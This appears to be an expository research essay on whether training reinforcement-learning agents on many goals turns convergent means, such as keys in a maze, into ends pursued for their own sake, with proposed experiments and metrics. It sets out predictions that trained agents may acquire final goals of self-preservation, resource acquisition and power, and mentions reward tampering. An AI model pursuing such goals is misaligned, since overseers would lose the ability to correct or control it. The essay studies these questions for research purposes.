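# Does training on many goals turn useful means into ends? How to test it in artificial agents

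## The question and the rival predictions

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program, called the agent, by letting it act in an environment and scoring the results. Engineers often train a single agent on many goals. A convergent means is something that helps with most goals in a given set, such as tools, information, or a position that leaves many routes open. It is an empirical question whether the agent learns to use such a means only when its goal calls for it or comes to pursue it whatever its goal, the way some people go on saving long after they have enough.

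Suppose an agent trains in small mazes of rooms, with a new goal on each attempt, such as reaching the blue tile, carrying the ball to the lamp or switching off the alarm. Locked doors block most of the mazes, so in about eight attempts out of ten the fastest route begins with fetching a key from somewhere on the floor. After a few million attempts the agent does this well. The experimenter then gives it the goal of reaching the blue tile and puts both in the same room, with no door between them and the key in a corner six steps out of the way. The agent can see the whole maze. Does it still fetch the key?

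If the agent keeps fetching the key under many goals that make the key useless, it has a residual drive, which is a tendency to pursue a means even when the agent could tell that the means is useless or costly for its current goal. The last condition excludes mistakes, such as fetching the key after misreading the map. If the agent walks straight to the tile when the key is useless but still fetches the key whenever a door is in the way, it has shared competence, a skill that serves many goals and that the agent uses only when the current goal calls for it.

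Training scores would probably not reveal the difference. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a similar case, a maze game in which a mouse uses keys to open chests and only the chests bring reward. In most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, a mouse that valued keys for their own sake would behave much like one that valued only chests, because every key is worth fetching. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the two usually behave differently, because the key-valuing mouse makes detours for surplus keys. An agent trained only on the first kind of level never encounters the situation that would tell them apart.

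### Reward, value and goals as inputs

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the basic loop. The agent observes the environment, its policy picks an action, and the environment responds with a new observation. The policy is simply the rule for picking actions. In most current systems it is a neural network, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights so that actions which led to reward become more likely. The reward function R attaches a number to taking an action in a given state. One run, from a starting state until the agent reaches its goal or the time runs out, is an episode. The value function of a policy π gives the total reward that the agent can expect from a state onwards:

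V_π(s₀) = E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ) | s₀ ]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E is the average over any randomness in the environment and the policy.

Picking up the key earns no reward, but holding it in front of a locked door has high value because the reward is then only a few steps away. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) draws the same distinction between reward, an immediate measure of performance, and value, a long-run one, and adds that an effective agent chooses by value. Good training should therefore produce a high value estimate for holding the key. This estimate is not a sign of a drive as long as it falls when the goal changes.

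Mixing value into a reward function can lead an agent to perform very badly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, call a goal terminal if it is an end in itself and instrumental if it is a means to one. They study reward functions that blend the two. Up to shifting and scaling, the blend is (1 − β)·r + β·V*, where r is the true reward, V* is the value of a state under the best policy, and β, above 0 and at most 1, is the degree of confusion. Their example has three states. The agent waits a long time in a common state, passes through an instrumental state with a reward of −1, reaches a terminal state with a large reward M, and goes back to waiting. Suppose someone mistakenly assigns the instrumental state a reward of M/20. If M is large enough and the wait long enough, the best policy for that mistaken reward is to stay in the instrumental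 state forever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst average the environment allows.

Marklund and colleagues study reward functions that people write down or infer from human choices. A residual drive would be a similar confusion of means with ends, but inside an agent whose reward function was correct. Their result also relies on an environment where the agent can rarely revisit the rewarding state but can stay in the instrumental one indefinitely. A maze with a single key doesn't meet that condition, though a world with many things to gather might.

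A goal-conditioned agent receives its current goal as an input, along with its observations. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes the usual scheme. Each goal g has its own reward function r_g. Every episode begins by drawing a starting state and a goal, the goal stays fixed until the episode ends, and both the policy and the value function take it as an input. Earlier designs kept a separate value function for every goal, according to the survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Later ones used a single function for all goals. This sharing makes a residual drive possible, because whatever the network learns about keys under one goal is available under all the others, including those where it does not apply.

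Multi-task training is the broader term for training one agent on many tasks, whether or not it is explicitly told which task it faces. In procedural generation, a program builds new levels, so memorising a few layouts does not help. In open-ended training, the set of tasks keeps changing as the agent improves.

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind combined all of these. Their system, XLand, generates three-dimensional worlds and multiplayer games. A goal in XLand is a logical formula over relations such as holding a purple sphere or being near a yellow one, and the agent receives the formula as input. The trained agent experimented with objects until it found an arrangement that satisfied its goal. It also sought out other players to gather information about them, "irrespective of its goal". This could be a residual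 drive for information. But the remark is qualitative, "its" may refer to the other player, and knowing what the opponent is doing is useful for a great many goals in a multiplayer game. Testing for such a drive would require a goal for which the other player is irrelevant and a penalty for going to look.

### From useful means to final goals

The observation that very different goals call for the same means predates these experiments. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that certain means would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals intact, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

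This thesis is about an agent's reasons for acting, which can stop applying. Bostrom argues that an agent that places no final value on its own survival would still often protect itself, because it can do more for its goal if it survives. In the standard formal model, though, information that will never affect a decision has no value, and he sees no general reason to expect an agent to seek useless knowledge. By the same reasoning, an agent that fits his thesis perfectly doesn't pick up a key when no door is in the way. He also dislikes the word "drive", which the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had used for these tendencies, because it suggests a psychological pull. People file their tax returns for sound instrumental reasons without having a drive to do so. A residual drive is closer to the sense he rejected, since it is a pull that persists after the reason for it is gone, although the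 term doesn't imply that the agent feels anything.

Bostrom also points out that an agent whose whole goal is to make 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources indefinitely, to check its count again and again, if acquiring them had no downside. An agent in the maze could likewise pick up a key in case it had overlooked a door, if fetching the key had no downside. In a test, then, fetching the key counts as evidence of a drive only if the detour has a downside and the agent can see that there is no door.

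Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made a different claim in 2021. He pointed out that Bostrom's thesis covers the goals an agent could have, but not which goals training will actually produce. He therefore asked whether a wide range of training environments would push agents towards the same aims, and saw two ways this could happen. An agent might acquire some other final goal and pursue resources for its sake, which is Bostrom's account applied to training. Or the resources might become final goals themselves, which Ngo called convergent final goals. He predicted that agents trained in sufficiently rich environments, on a sufficiently difficult objective, will develop final goals of preserving themselves, acquiring resources and knowledge, and gaining power.

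If agents with these final goals score better in training than agents without them, the optimiser will tend to instil the goals, and the agent need not work anything out for this to happen. In the maze, training would produce weights that favour going to the key for its own sake, replacing a calculation about doors that the agent would otherwise repeat each time. Ngo thought that humans had probably acquired similar final goals for many of the same reasons.

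Ngo put two limits on the prediction. First, training environments differ from the world and may reward different things. If an agent cannot improve itself during training, training will not give it self-improvement as a final goal, although the agent may later infer that self-improvement would serve the goals it has. Second, optimisers search by making small adjustments to what the agent already does. Tampering with the reward signal might earn a high reward, but an agent will rarely discover it during training, so the optimiser is unlikely to instil it directly. (Ngo set aside the case in which other AI systems supply the feedback.) Given these limits, the key is a good test case, because every maze contains one and the agent will step on it by accident early on. If training instils final goals of this kind anywhere, it should do so here. A negative result would therefore count against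 the prediction, or at least against its proposed mechanism, though Ngo was writing about artificial general intelligence and a maze agent is far from that.

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) gave a more cautious version of the idea. Their rule of thumb is that a policy is more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. They grant that training on a wider range of tasks would remove many accidental correlations, but some might survive. Their example is that many real-world tasks require acquiring resources, so training could repeatedly reinforce the goal of acquiring them. In an endnote, they also suggest that a goal is terminal in the strict sense if the network pursues it even when it is not instrumentally useful, which is what the test with the key in the corner checks.

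### Two other explanations

A goal-conditioned agent that can see both the goal and the doors has the information it needs to learn when a key is worth fetching. In the imagined maze, the useful share, the fraction of training tasks in which the means is worth the steps it takes, is 0.8. In the remaining fifth of episodes, every detour to the key wastes steps. Training therefore favours a policy that fetches the key only when it is worth the detour, and how strongly it does so depends on the useful share and on how many steps the detour takes. On this account, good training ends in shared competence, and an agent that still fetches useless keys has not finished learning.

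Wider training should then help, and some evidence suggests that it does. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a platform game where the coin always lay at the right-hand end. The agents learned to run right and generally ignored the coin when the experimenters moved it. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The levels were already procedurally generated, but that variety had not been enough because it never separated the coin from the right-hand end. The same should hold for keys. Adding a thousand goals that all lie behind locked doors would strengthen the association between the key and reward, whereas adding a few dozen in open rooms might weaken it. Ngo's prediction and shared competence are therefore closer than they look. They differ on whether realistic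 training includes enough cases where the means isn't needed, and on whether the agent generalizes from those cases to goals it has never seen.

A third possibility is that an apparent drive is only an attraction to a conspicuous object. Keys are distinctive, and approaching them has usually led to reward. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent on keys and chests, and it gathered keys it had no use for. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only show the keys it already holds. Reaching the icons would not give the agent more keys, so this behavior looks much more like a response to the image of a key than an attempt to have keys.

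Language models show something comparable. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate a text grid to a goal square. In runs with a key but no door, the model still picked up the key 17% of the time, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. They call the key a distractor. A learned association between keys and progress would be enough to produce these figures, and the model does not seem strongly driven to collect the key, since it left it behind in 83% of runs.

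*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides evidence against the strong version of this account, which holds that there is no stable aim behind the behaviour. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach one coloured shape, or two different ones in succession, and then offered each agent pairs of objects, many of them in combinations it had never met. A single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back from the fitting. Mere distraction would not easily explain such orderly preferences. However, the preferences depended largely on appearance, with shape generally counting for more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second. An attraction can therefore be stable and still concern only how an object looks. Agents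 whose training goals covered more distinct features also went on to pursue more kinds of object, which casts some doubt on the hope that wider training cures the problem. But the agents received no goal as input, so they could not learn that an object matters under one goal and not under another.

### What each account predicts for the key

The accounts give different answers for the maze agent once the experimenter varies more than the position of the key.

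| Test | Residual drive | Shared competence | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key is useless, six steps away and in plain view | The agent fetches it under most goals | The agent walks past | The agent fetches it now and then, mostly when it is close or conspicuous |
| An equally striking object that never opened anything lies in the key's place | The agent ignores it | The agent ignores it | The agent approaches it about as often as the key |
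| The key has a new look, and the agent has learned that it opens doors | The agent fetches it even when no door is in the way | The agent fetches it only for doors | The pull weakens or disappears |
| Training adds many goals for which the key is useless | The habit fades for those goals and may persist for new ones | Useless detours disappear, for new goals too | The pull may remain, or spread to other objects |

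The top row cannot separate a drive from salience, so a count of useless keys is weak evidence on its own. The bottom row needs the most care. Ngo and colleagues allow that a policy might learn a misaligned goal along with narrow exceptions for the relatively few cases where pursuing that goal is not rewarded. A maze agent of that kind would head for the key by default and hold back only in the open-room tasks it had practised, so it would behave like a competent agent on every training task. The difference would appear only under a held-out goal, which the experimenter keeps out of training and uses only for testing. Even there, a single useless detour could come from a drive or from a failure to understand the new goal, so the experimenter also has to check that the agent can carry out that goal when no key is in the room.

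## How training on many goals could turn a means into an end

Training discourages a useless detour only as much as the detour lowers the agent's average score. When most goals need the means, pursuing it under the other goals may lower that average only slightly.

### The cost of an unconditional habit

Suppose that fetching the key costs c steps, and that it saves b steps whenever a locked door is in the way, which happens in a share p of the training tasks. Score an agent that never fetches the key at zero. An agent that always fetches it pays c in every task and saves b in a share p of them, so its average gain per task is

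pb − c

An agent that fetches the key only when a door is in the way pays only when it benefits, and gains

p(b − c)

The difference between the two, c(1 − p), is what an agent gains by telling the tasks apart. It is the price of a wasted detour multiplied by how often one occurs. With c = 2 and b = 5 the figures are:

| Useful share p | Always fetching | Fetching only when useful | Gain from discriminating |
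|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 2.95 | 2.97 | 0.02 |

Always fetching the key beats never fetching it when p exceeds c/b, which is 0.4 here. At p = 0.5, an agent that always fetches the key could triple its score by fetching it only when needed. At p = 0.99, the same agent already gets more than 99% of the maximum score. So the more convergent a means is, the weaker the pressure against treating it as an end. This lends some support to Ngo's prediction that training will instil convergent final goals.

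The difference depends on the length of the detour but not on b, the amount the key saves when the agent needs it, as long as the key is worth fetching at all. A 20-step detour that is useless in one task out of a hundred produces as much pressure as a 2-step detour that is useless in one out of ten. A residual drive is therefore most likely for things that are nearly always useful and take few steps to pick up.

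A habit that wastes few steps in training can waste many more later. If an agent always fetches the key after training at p = 0.99, and is then moved to tasks where the key helps only one time in ten, it will take an average of 1.8 more steps per task than an agent that fetches the key only when it helps. That is ninety times the difference at p = 0.99.

An agent can have many chances to learn even when the average gain is small. At p = 0.99, the key is useless in 10,000 of every million training episodes. In Langosco and colleagues' coin game, 2% of levels made a large difference. But an agent that ran past the coin could lose the level's whole reward, while a useless detour only adds two steps. Experiments would need to test whether an optimiser learns from a two-step difference when episode length also varies for other reasons.

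### What the sum leaves out

The calculation assumes that the agent can tell useful keys from useless ones without using any extra steps. Suppose instead that this takes k steps per task. Discriminating is then worthwhile only if c(1 − p) is greater than k, or p is below 1 − k/c. With c = 2 and k = 0.1, the unconditional habit is better for any p above 0.95. Limited capacity and time spent on planning could have a similar effect in a neural network, even though it doesn't literally use extra steps to tell the keys apart.

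*On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025), a review of how people and animals come to value things, suggests that brains save effort in this way. Working out all the consequences of an action is intractable in most real situations, as it is in chess. If money leads to good things in most contexts, seeking money regardless of context makes the problem much easier. For the maze agent, k is probably small, since the agent has to notice doors anyway to find its way around. k would be larger for a means whose usefulness depends on something remote or hard to see.

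When the agent can't tell whether there is a door ahead, it should fetch the key if it puts the chance of a door above c/b, which is 0.4 in the example. So even an agent with no residual drive will fetch some keys that turn out to be useless.

The bigger omission is generalisation. The sum gives each policy's average score over the training tasks but doesn't determine how the policy behaves on other tasks. This is clearest at p = 1, where there is no pressure to discriminate and the agent's behaviour in an open room depends entirely on how the network generalises from what it has learned.

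### Learned rewards in animals

Psychologists have long studied a similar process. Clark Hull's drive theory, from the 1940s, traced all motivation to bodily needs such as hunger and thirst. A neutral stimulus that regularly accompanies the relief of a need becomes rewarding too, an effect known in Hull's theory as secondary reinforcement and now called conditioned reinforcement. *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* recounts an early example from B. F. Skinner, in which rats first heard a click together with food and later pressed a lever for the click alone. Dog trainers who use clickers rely on the same effect.

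Rigoli describes an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues that tested whether rats press a lever to see a cue only because they expect food to follow. The rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then put them off the sugar water by giving it together with lithium chloride, which made them ill. The rats kept pressing a lever to see the cue, so the cue had turned from a means into an end within a single lifetime.

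Direct pairing seems to matter for whether a means comes to be valued for itself. *Preconditioned cues have no value* reports that rats would work for cue A if they learned that it led to cue B after B had come to signal sucrose. They would not work for A if they learned this before B signaled anything, although they could in principle have put the two facts together. If artificial agents are similar, an agent that infers that keys are useful would be less likely to value them for themselves than one that has repeatedly encountered keys on the way to reward.

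Another experiment that Rigoli reports resembles training at p = 1. Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then fed some of them until they were full. When the lever delivered no food, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones. The full rats had only ever eaten this food when hungry, so they had had no chance to learn that it was worth little to them when full. Once the lever delivered food again, a few trials were enough for them to stop pressing.

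Skinner also made a related conjecture, that a stimulus paired with several kinds of reward, such as food and water, would become more valuable than one paired with a single kind. He gave money as an example. According to Rigoli, experiments have given this "at best modest support". So there is good evidence that animals can come to value a means for itself, but much weaker evidence that this is more likely when the means serves many ends.

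Secondary reinforcers also tend to wear off. If the click never comes with food again, the rat eventually stops working for it, a process that psychologists call extinction. (The value may not be gone for good. In related experiments, responses that had died out came back when the animal met the stimulus in a new setting.)

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) explains why exploration didn't fit this pattern. Under some conditions, hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and will cross an electrified grid to do it. Monkeys press a bar to look out of a window. Hull's theory would require these animals to have learned that exploring leads to food or safety. But children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned much of this, and the chance to explore stays rewarding without being paired with food again.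 Most psychologists therefore concluded that the motive is innate. Exploring helped the animals' ancestors survive and reproduce, so evolution made it rewarding in itself.

This conclusion is open to dispute, and Rigoli thinks curiosity might be better described as acquired. But if the conclusion is right, evolution has already done on a large scale what Ngo expects training to do.

### Searching for the best reward function

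Singh and colleagues turned the evolutionary story into a formal problem. Their framework keeps apart two things that reinforcement learning usually treats as one. Fitness F is what the designer, or evolution, ultimately cares about. The reward function r is what the agent learns from during its life. The optimal reward function for an agent A is the one that leads to the highest average fitness when A learns from it:

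r* = argmax over r of E_E E_h [ F(h) ]

E in the subscript is an environment drawn at random from some set, and h is the full history of an agent with reward r learning and acting in it. There are two nested searches. In the inner one, each agent starts from scratch and learns how to get reward in its own environment. The outer one compares whole lifetimes and keeps the reward function whose agents ended up fittest.

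The obvious candidate for a reward function is one that rewards fitness directly. Because it is always among the options, the optimal reward function can never do worse than it, and the interesting cases are those where the optimal function does better. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) reported the first test, in which the better function rewarded a means to fitness.

An agent lives for 75,000 steps in a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating adds to its fitness, but it can't eat while thirsty. After a drink, it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. The three researchers tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst. Every function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised the agent for being thirsty while hungry, even though water contributes nothing to fitness directly. The penalty had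 to be about the right size, and 0.04 worked best. Some functions made not being thirsty so rewarding that the agents drank at the expense of eating.

The 2010 paper has two further experiments. In the first, the grid contains two boxes. A closed box holds food, but the food escapes unless the agent opens the box and eats on the next step. An open box closes with probability 0.1 per step. The boxes are in different corners in different environments, so each agent has to learn the way to them. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, this time based on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. They used two kinds of lifetime: one of 10,000 steps with food available throughout, and one of 20,000 steps with food available only in the second half.

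In both cases the best reward function rewarded opening boxes as well as eating. When food was available throughout, a hungry agent received 0.1 or 0.2 when a box was half open, compared with 0.3 or 0.7 for having eaten and slightly negative amounts for everything else. When food was available only in the second half, agents spent the first 10,000 steps running between empty boxes, so they already knew where to go when the food arrived. The reward function again had to balance opening boxes against eating, since others led agents to open the boxes even more often but not to stop and eat.

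In those first 10,000 steps, the agent keeps opening boxes that have always been empty, which looks very much like a residual drive. But the reward function could depend only on hunger and on whether the boxes were open, so no function in the search could have rewarded opening boxes only in the second half of life. In the earlier sum, k was infinite. Opening empty boxes was also useful over the whole lifetime, because it gave the agent practice.

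The second experiment concerns exploration. A bird-like agent lives in three short corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the agent eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can't see a worm until it is standing on it. It plans its moves with a learned model that wrongly takes what it sees at the moment to be the full state of the world, and so expects worms where it has found them before. The candidate reward functions combined a reward for eating with a bonus for taking an action that the agent had not taken recently in that spot. Average results over a life of 10,000 steps were:

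| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating got stuck and did far worse than one that moved at random. The best reward function gave most of its weight to novelty. Exploration stays useful here because there is always another worm to find, and the novelty bonus never runs out.

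Singh and colleagues contrast these rewards with shaping rewards, which are bonuses for progress designed to leave the best policy unchanged. Adding shaping rewards has the same effect as starting the agent with different value estimates, and further learning eventually removes this effect. The novelty bonus had to last and change the agent's goal, because an agent with such a poor model of the world would fail if it sought only worms.

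On this view, intrinsic rewards largely compensate for the agent's limits. The paper quotes the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue similarly that if people fully understood how the world works, evolution would do best to make them care only about their number of descendants. Because their understanding is incomplete, it helps if they also care about eating and sex. This argument supports valuing a means as an end only for agents that can't reliably work out when the means is useful, so it should weaken as agents become more capable.

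### Rewards that stop when the means is no longer useful

Trying thousands of reward functions one by one works only in tiny worlds. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list of candidates with a neural network that produces the reward. Gradient steps adjusted the network to improve how well agents that learned from it did over their lifetimes. Each agent still began with a random policy. Unlike the earlier reward functions, the network received the agent's whole history as input, including past episodes.

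In one of their environments, Key-Box, the agent must pick up a key before it can open any of three boxes. Opening a box ends the episode and brings a reward that varies by box and by lifetime. Picking up the key brings no reward. Agents trained on the task reward alone never learned to open a box, while those trained on the network's reward explored almost optimally. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the network had learned that every box requires the key.

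This is the closest these experiments come to the key in the maze, but the useful share in Key-Box is 1. No lifetime included a box that was already open, so it is unknown whether the learned reward would have led an agent to seek a useless key.

Another of their environments, Empty Rooms, does include a means that stops being useful. An invisible goal lies somewhere in four rooms and stays in the same place for a lifetime of 200 episodes. The agent must explore to find the goal, but exploring after that wastes time. The search over reward functions produced a curiosity that lasted only while it was useful. The learned reward drew agents to places they had not yet visited, and once they had found the goal, it drew them straight back there. Two standard curiosity bonuses, designed by hand, hindered agents by continuing to reward exploration after they had found the goal.

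The empty boxes and Empty Rooms differ mainly in what information the reward function could use. In Empty Rooms, it could depend on whether the agent had already found the goal. When Zheng and colleagues limited the network's input to the current step, performance fell in all their environments. A goal-conditioned agent that can see the doors has similar access to information, but training must also press it to distinguish when the means is useful from when it isn't. That pressure was strong in Empty Rooms, because exploration became useless in every lifetime in which the agent found the goal. No experiment here combines full information with a useful share of 0.99.

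### Does this carry over to ordinary training?

These experiments differ in an important way from how engineers usually train an agent on many goals. In the experiments, only the reward function passes from one lifetime to the next. Each new agent starts with no knowledge of its own, so anything worth remembering about keys has to be encoded as a reward. Ordinary training has a fixed reward function and no outer search. It keeps the network's weights from one episode to the next, so the network can simply store the rule that locked doors need keys.

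Rewarding a means also helped because the agents had short lives and poor models. Singh and colleagues accept that an agent with enough time in an unchanging environment, and a good enough learning algorithm, would learn the best policy from a reward for fitness alone. An agent that trains for millions of episodes is much closer to those conditions. The experiments therefore show that making a means into an end can be a good solution for a limited learner, but not that ordinary training will find that solution.

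A means can also get into a reward function without any search, if the function is learned from people's choices. Marklund and colleagues consider a person who compares two steps an agent might take and judges each by its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. A common method for learning rewards from such choices assumes that people look only at the immediate reward. With enough comparisons, the learned reward function therefore equals the value function, apart from a constant. They point to an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in this general way on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely because the learned function rewarded it for being there. As in their three-state example, though, the error is already in the reward function.

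A network could hold something that works like a reward function even if nobody built one into it. Work by Zheng and colleagues gives this some support. They describe their method, which learns a reward function, as a special case of RL². In RL², a single recurrent network learns across whole lifetimes, and no separate part of it serves as a reward. RL² did better than the learned reward in their comparison, so one network can evidently hold the same useful knowledge as a separate reward function.

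Zheng and colleagues then reversed the controls, swapping left with right and up with down. New agents that learned from the transferred reward coped well, but the RL² network did badly. This suggests that the network had stored ways of moving more than an aim it could pursue with other moves. The evidence is limited, since someone driving a car with reversed steering would also do badly for a while, even if they still wanted to reach the same destination. Still, the test is useful because a residual drive should survive a change in the actions needed to satisfy it, at least once the agent has had time to adapt.

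Brown and Young provide more direct evidence from shape-seeking agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. When the goals in the two training stages shared a feature, such as the same shape, the agents came to favour that feature more strongly, which made it harder for them to form new preferences. A network can therefore build up value for whatever its goals share, which is roughly the claim the reply depends on. However, the shared feature was part of each goal, not a means to it.

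Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, looked at what happens when the reward stops. Their agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid, with a small penalty for every step forward. For the first 6,000 episodes, a simulated caregiver rewarded it for reaching a green square. Then the caregiver left, and the agent went on learning. An ordinary agent soon stopped going to the square at all, much like a rat that no longer gets food with its click. A second agent had an extra network that learned to predict the caregiver's rewards and supplied them after the caregiver left. This agent kept going to the square. But Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built that network in, so the experiment doesn't show that one would emerge by itself.

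Extinction should remove a learned attraction to keys once keys stop leading to reward, but only through further learning. A residual drive could therefore remain if the experimenter freezes the network's weights before testing it, because the agent will keep whatever attraction it had at the end of training. While training on many goals continues, keys still lead to reward in a share p of the tasks.

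The simplest model of conditioning, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, shows what this could lead to. As Rigoli sets it out, the value V of a stimulus moves after each trial by a fraction α of the gap between the reward R that followed and the value so far:

V ← V + α(R − V)

Suppose a learner keeps a single value V for the key across all its goals. Let R be the number of steps the key saves, which is b = 5 when there is a locked door and 0 when there isn't. If a fraction p of the goals involve a locked door, V settles around the average, pb. At p = 0.9 that is 4.5, well above the 2 steps it takes to fetch the key, so the learner fetches it every time, even when the room is open. Each open room lowers V a little, but the next locked door raises it again, so the learner keeps fetching the key. A learner that keeps separate values for tasks with and without a locked door ends up with values of 5 and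 0, so it doesn't fetch the key when there is no locked door.

An agent that learns in the first way has a residual drive whenever pb is greater than c, even without an outer search, a mistaken reward function or a short life. A goal-conditioned network could in principle learn in the second way. But because its goals share weights, an update in front of a locked door can also raise the value the network assigns to keys in open rooms. How far later updates undo this depends on how often the agent trains in open rooms and how much reward it loses there by picking up a useless key.

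## Defining a drive so that it can be told from competence

An agent has a residual drive for a means if it tends to pursue the means even when three conditions hold:

1. The means does not serve the agent's current goal.
2. The agent can tell that it doesn't.
3. Pursuing the means sets back the current goal, for instance by adding steps.

A single detour doesn't establish a tendency. The behaviour has to recur across many goals and layouts, including held-out goals.

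In a small maze, experimenters can use a planning program to check whether a key is useless by comparing the shortest route to the goal with and without the key. Without this check, every competent agent would appear to have a drive, since competent agents fetch keys for locked doors. The check applies to each key separately. For example, Langosco and colleagues tested their key-gathering agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. Half of those keys could still open a chest, so only the surplus keys count towards a drive.

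The agent must be able to tell that the key is useless, because otherwise pursuing it could be a mistake. Psychologists face the same problem when they test for habits by making a reward worthless and watching whether the subject still works for it. If the reward has kept some of its value, continuing to work is sensible, and Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that researchers will then mistake goal-directed actions for habits. An artificial agent should be able to see in its input that the door is missing, and should also use that kind of information elsewhere, for example by taking different routes in open and locked mazes that contain no key.

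Picking up the key reveals very little about what an agent values if the agent gives up nothing to do it. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square x, sometimes passing a square y on the way. It may value only x, or it may also value y a little and visit it when that doesn't lengthen the path. Likewise, if the key lies on the shortest route to the goal, we can't tell whether the agent values the key itself.

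A residual drive can reduce an agent's performance only slightly, so an agent can have one without being a clear case of goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reserves that term for a model that is capable of the intended goal but whose behaviour fits some other goal instead. An agent that reaches every goal two steps late, with a key it didn't need, still does more or less what its designers intended.

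### Measuring how often and at what price

Picking up useless objects doesn't by itself show a drive, because agents also pick things up by accident. In one of Shah and colleagues' environments, an agent earns reward for collecting apples while monsters chase it, and it can collect shields for protection. An agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always around, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on longer episodes also picked up some shields after the monsters were gone, but only about as many as an agent moving at random.

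A random agent is a crude baseline, since a trained agent covers the ground differently. It is better to give the same agent a neutral object, one that looks about as striking as the key and appeared in training about as often, but never did anything. Let q(c) be the share of episodes in which the agent picks up an object that lies c steps out of its way. Excess gathering is the difference between the two rates at the same detour:

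E(c) = q_key(c) − q_neutral(c)

The price of gathering measures how strong the tendency is. It is the smallest detour at which the agent picks up the useless key no more than half as often as when the key is free:

price = the smallest c for which q_key(c) ≤ ½ · q_key(0)

To measure the free rate q(0), the experimenter can offer two equally short routes and put the key on one of them, because the agent would always pick up a key in a corridor it had to use.

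Animal researchers use a similar method, the consumer demand test. *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand* describes this test, in which an animal has to work for a good and the amount of work it will do indicates how strongly it prefers that good. Researchers also draw demand curves. *Evaluating contributions of progressive ratio analysis to economic metrics of demand* explains that these curves start from how much of the good the animal takes when the required work doesn't limit it.

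The invented figures below show how the results might look for an agent with a moderate drive. Every detour adds an even number of steps because the grid allows movement in only four directions.

| Detour c | Key | Neutral object | Excess gathering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

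The excess of 0.30 with no detour doesn't count as a drive, because the agent gives up nothing for the key. The excess of 0.26 with a six-step detour does count if the other conditions hold. The agent's pickup rate for the key falls to half its free rate, 0.40, at a detour of about 4.7 steps, compared with about 1.3 steps for the neutral object.

Comparisons between agents that discount later rewards at different rates should use lost reward instead of steps. Suppose a reward t steps away is worth γᵗ of its full value, and the goal is ten steps away. An agent that takes a detour that adds six steps then loses about 5% of the full reward if γ is 0.99, but only about 0.6% if γ is 0.999.

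### Other reasons to fetch a useless key

Subtracting the rate for the neutral object removes most of the effect of random wandering. It removes the effect of visual salience only if the two objects are equally conspicuous to the agent, which is hard to judge by eye. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the effect and traced it to the colour channel the agent had learned to use to detect its target. Changing only the random seed for training could switch the preference from colour to shape. Experimenters should therefore train many agents, swap the appearance of the key and the neutral object in half of them, and report each agent separately. An average pickup rate of 0.5 could come from ten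 agents that each fetch the key half the time, or from five that always fetch it and five that never do.

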